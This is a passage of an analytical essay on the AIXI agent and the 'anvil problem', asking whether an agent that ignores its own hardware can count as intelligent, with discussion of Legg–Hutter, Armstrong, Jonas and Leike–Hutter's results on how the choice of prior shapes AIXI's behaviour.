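Legg and Hutter defend a similar omission, that of efficiency from their definition of intelligence. They argue that if limits on computing are unavoidable, every real machine will face them anyway. If a new kind of computer overcame those limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. A rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would also not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The same reasoning could apply to fragility, since every real machine can break, and an unbreakable one would be no less intelligent.

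Legg and Hutter also compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, although no set of practical tests can prove that a sequence meets this standard. If they instead defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define the ideal as clearly as possible and then look for better tests.

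This is a good defence of an uncomputable definition, but a weaker defence of ignoring an agent's hardware. The definition of randomness leaves out only our means of checking a sequence, while AIXI's definition leaves out part of any real reasoner. Whether that matters depends on the question, just as a theory without friction predicts the orbits of planets very well but is useless for designing brakes. The omission may make no difference for a chess computer in a locked room, but for a robot next to a hammer, it can make AIXI expect a reward of 5.01 when the actual reward is 0.51.

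A good simplification also lets people put back what it left out. Physicists can add friction as another force and keep the laws of motion. Wyeth's redefined AIXI comes closest to this because it changes the agent's behaviour only on off-policy histories, where the original equation leaves that behaviour open. Ring and Orseau's equation departs further from AIXI because it drops the maximum over future actions.

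Another defence is that people were intelligent even though they believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies. But pain and fear protected those people whatever they believed, while AIXI has only its predictions to protect it.

### Means and ends

One defence holds that an agent's intelligence doesn't depend on what it values. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency, the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide variety of situations. AIXI is his theoretical example. A designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward, and AIXI will pursue the reward equally well whatever the goal is.

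Armstrong makes two exceptions. A goal can be so complicated that it cripples the agent, for example if the agent takes twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. A goal can also refer to the agent's own intelligence, and an agent that wanted to be much less efficient wouldn't remain intelligent for long.

AIXI's goal of maximising reward falls under neither exception, because it is simple and doesn't refer to AIXI's intelligence. So on Armstrong's view, placing no final value on its hardware doesn't make AIXI less intelligent. AIμ places no final value on its hardware either, but it protects that hardware as a means to reward.

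However, the anvil problem is mainly about how AIXI pursues its goal. If the hammer ends AIXI's rewards, a robot that smashes its processor for 0.51 instead of collecting 5.0 fails at its own goal, so it is inefficient by Armstrong's standard. Under orthogonality, AIXI can be intelligent without valuing its hardware for its own sake, but that doesn't justify a false prediction about what happens when the hardware breaks.

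Armstrong also describes a thought experiment in which this kind of mistake can be avoided. He imagines an AIXI-like agent with impossible resources that designs a realistic agent to pursue its goals in our world. If the designer is outside our world, nothing here can damage its processor, so it can safely assume that it will keep choosing its own actions. It only has to predict what will happen to the machine it builds. A designer that predicts this accurately would reject a robot that wrecks itself for 0.01 and build a more careful one.

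### A stake in one's own survival

Some definitions link intelligence to life. Legg and Hutter quote the roboticist Kevin Warwick, who called it "the mental ability to sustain successful life". In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an organism must constantly renew its own matter to survive, so its existence is always at risk and the world matters to it. A machine that merely pursues a target has no such concern. If intelligence requires this kind of concern, AIXI isn't intelligent, because nothing is at stake for it when its reward is low.

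In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that have soft, vulnerable bodies and need to keep their internal condition within safe limits. They hoped this would give the robots something like feelings, which could guide their behaviour.

Survival alone is a poor measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that if survival or the number of offspring were the standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. A follower of Jonas could agree and still hold that intelligence requires a stake in survival. But this requirement seems too strict. A dying mathematician who no longer cares whether she lives can still prove theorems. The follower of Jonas would have to say that her body still has a stake in survival.

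Legg and Hutter give a more general reply to anyone who thinks intelligence needs a special inner quality, such as consciousness or understanding. If the quality improves performance in some well-defined environment, their measure already takes it into account. If it doesn't, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. A stake in survival may have no visible effect, since Ring and Orseau's survival agent can behave exactly like their reward-seeking agent.

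The anvil problem does little to support Jonas's position. An AIXI that protected its processor perfectly would still not have to renew itself to exist, so it would fail Jonas's requirement. Someone who accepts this requirement rejects AIXI for the kind of thing it is, regardless of the behavior that the anvil problem describes.

### An act nobody has tried

People who agree on a definition of intelligence may still disagree about whether a particular destructive act was stupid. Suppose an agent has never tried a certain act. With probability *w* the act is deadly and worth nothing, and otherwise it is worth 10 in total. Refraining is worth 5. The act has an expected value of

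$$10\,(1-w)$$

so the agent should act only if *w* is below one half.

Because the agent has never tried the act, *w* depends heavily on the prior. Suppose that only two programs fit the agent's history. If the program in which the act is deadly is one bit longer than the other, *w* is 1/3 and acting is worth about 6.7. If it is one bit shorter, *w* is 2/3 and acting is worth about 3.3. A change of two bits in the programs' relative length therefore reverses the decision, and a different universal Turing machine could easily cause such a change. One agent may act and another refrain, even though both reason correctly from their priors.

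No method of learning removes the risk. If the act is deadly, an agent that tries it gets 0 instead of 5, and if it is harmless, an agent that never tries it gets 5 instead of 10. When an agent has no other way to tell these two worlds apart, any firm decision loses 5 in one of them, while tossing a coin has an expected loss of 2.5 in both. Humans face this problem as machines do, and so does any agent in Hutter's heaven and hell example. A definition of intelligence that required avoiding every irreversible mistake in an unknown world would therefore exclude every agent.

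Legg and Hutter make the related point that intelligence means choosing actions one would expect to succeed, even if they turn out badly. In their example, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth round, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent choice.

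This defence works for AIXI only if AIXI had no better warning than the player. Suppose a robot has watched hammers crush a hundred computers like its own, and each one stopped working for good. The robot is more like a player who has seen the questioner shoot a hundred other people in the thirteenth round. If it still puts its chance of losing its rewards below 1 in 450, its mistake is hard to blame on bad luck.

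The size of the gain matters too. An agent with a reasonable prior could take a fatal gamble for a large gain, but a fatal trade for an extra 0.01 suggests a problem with the agent's prior or how it learns.

### How much the prior can change

Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any rule. For any computable policy π, they construct a "dogmatic" prior, which gives a large weight to an environment that produces the same percepts as the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows π. If the agent departs from π, it gets a reward of 0 forever. As long as AIXI follows π, its experience never counts against this environment.

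Suppose the threatening environment has a hundred times the weight of the ordinary mixture. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible total discounted reward is 10, so departing from π is worth at most 10/101, or about 0.099. AIXI follows π as long as the expected total from doing so, calculated under the ordinary mixture, is more than 0.1.

If π is "always press L", AIXI expects 5.0 from obeying and never touches the hammer, even if the hammer is harmless. If π is "press R at once", AIXI smashes its hardware. It does so even if the ordinary mixture correctly predicts that all rewards will stop after the immediate 0.51, because AIXI falsely expects at most 0.099 from refusing.

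Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed last cycle. When there are two buttons, L and R, every program begins with one extra bit for each cycle. If the bit is 1, the universal Turing machine swaps the two buttons in that cycle. All combinations of these bits have equal weight, so AIXI always assigns L and R the same probability of triggering the hammer. Experience can't change this, because each cycle has its own bit. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

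These results also affect the Legg–Hutter measure, which Leike and Hutter call "entirely subjective". AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if it and the measure use the same universal Turing machine. For any version of AIXI, one can choose a different machine for the measure that gives most of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores below 0.001, while another agent scores above 0.999. Other choices of machine bring the score of a policy that does nothing as close as one likes to the highest score.

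In 2007, Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter describe the machines in their own constructions as unnatural, so their results don't show that this expectation was wrong. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

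One idea is to allow only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and that the standard machine can simulate, with few extra bits. This might not exclude a dogmatic prior. In the example with a hundredfold weight, the dogmatic machine needs about seven extra bits to run an ordinary program. To simulate the dogmatic machine, the standard machine needs a description of itself, the policy π and the strength of the threat, and a policy like "always press L" has a very short description. Someone must also choose the standard machine, which brings back the original problem.

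Hutter's other guarantee for AIXI was that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. Whenever two policies differ after some history, there is an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's next action and reward 0 forever otherwise. The property therefore doesn't distinguish a policy that immediately smashes its hardware from one that never does.

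Adding more exploration can make an agent less dependent on its prior. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average performance over time approaches the best still possible, whichever universal machine it uses. But it has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Approaching the best still possible is also a low standard after an irreversible mistake. Once an agent has destroyed its hardware and every action leads to a reward of 0, no policy could do better, so the agent counts as performing optimally.

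Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, though it may still serve as a gold standard. The name AIXI therefore covers a family of agents. Some protect their hardware and others destroy it, and the definition alone doesn't determine which is the most intelligent.

### Definition, upper bound and blueprint

The objection is strongest against AIXI as a blueprint for machines. A robot that follows AIXI's equation closely may destroy its processor for a trivial gain, and a faster computer wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Its engineers would have to choose a suitable prior, include damage in the reward and let the robot learn from faults it can recover from, none of which the equation requires. This is a serious criticism, but Hutter presents exact AIXI as a definition that nobody can build, not as a blueprint,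 so it matters more for people who build approximations.

AIXI also serves as an upper bound on performance. For a given prior, no policy has a higher expected reward, and the hammer doesn't change that theorem. The bound applies only to the average over all environments, since AIμ can do better in the one environment it knows. It also applies only to policies, so it doesn't cover Soares's trading game, in which the other robot responds to the program's code. AIXI is therefore a sound upper bound for tasks in which only the agent's outputs matter, such as chess against an opponent who sees only the moves, but not for physical machines in general.

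Whether the objection undermines AIXI as a definition of intelligence depends on what the definition applies to. If intelligence is a property of policies, the hammer is another feature of the environment, and AIXI chooses correctly given its prior. A critic must then challenge the prior. The results on dogmatic and indifferent priors give stronger grounds for doing so than the anvil problem, because they apply even to an agent whose computer is indestructible.

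If intelligence is a property of machines, the objection is much stronger. Armstrong, for example, defines an artificial intelligence as an algorithm that runs on some device and can achieve goals in varied situations. A machine that often destroys itself by mistake doesn't meet this standard, however good its policy is in theory. On this view, AIXI is an incomplete definition of intelligence because it doesn't distinguish a robot that carries its computer on board from one that receives the same decisions by radio.
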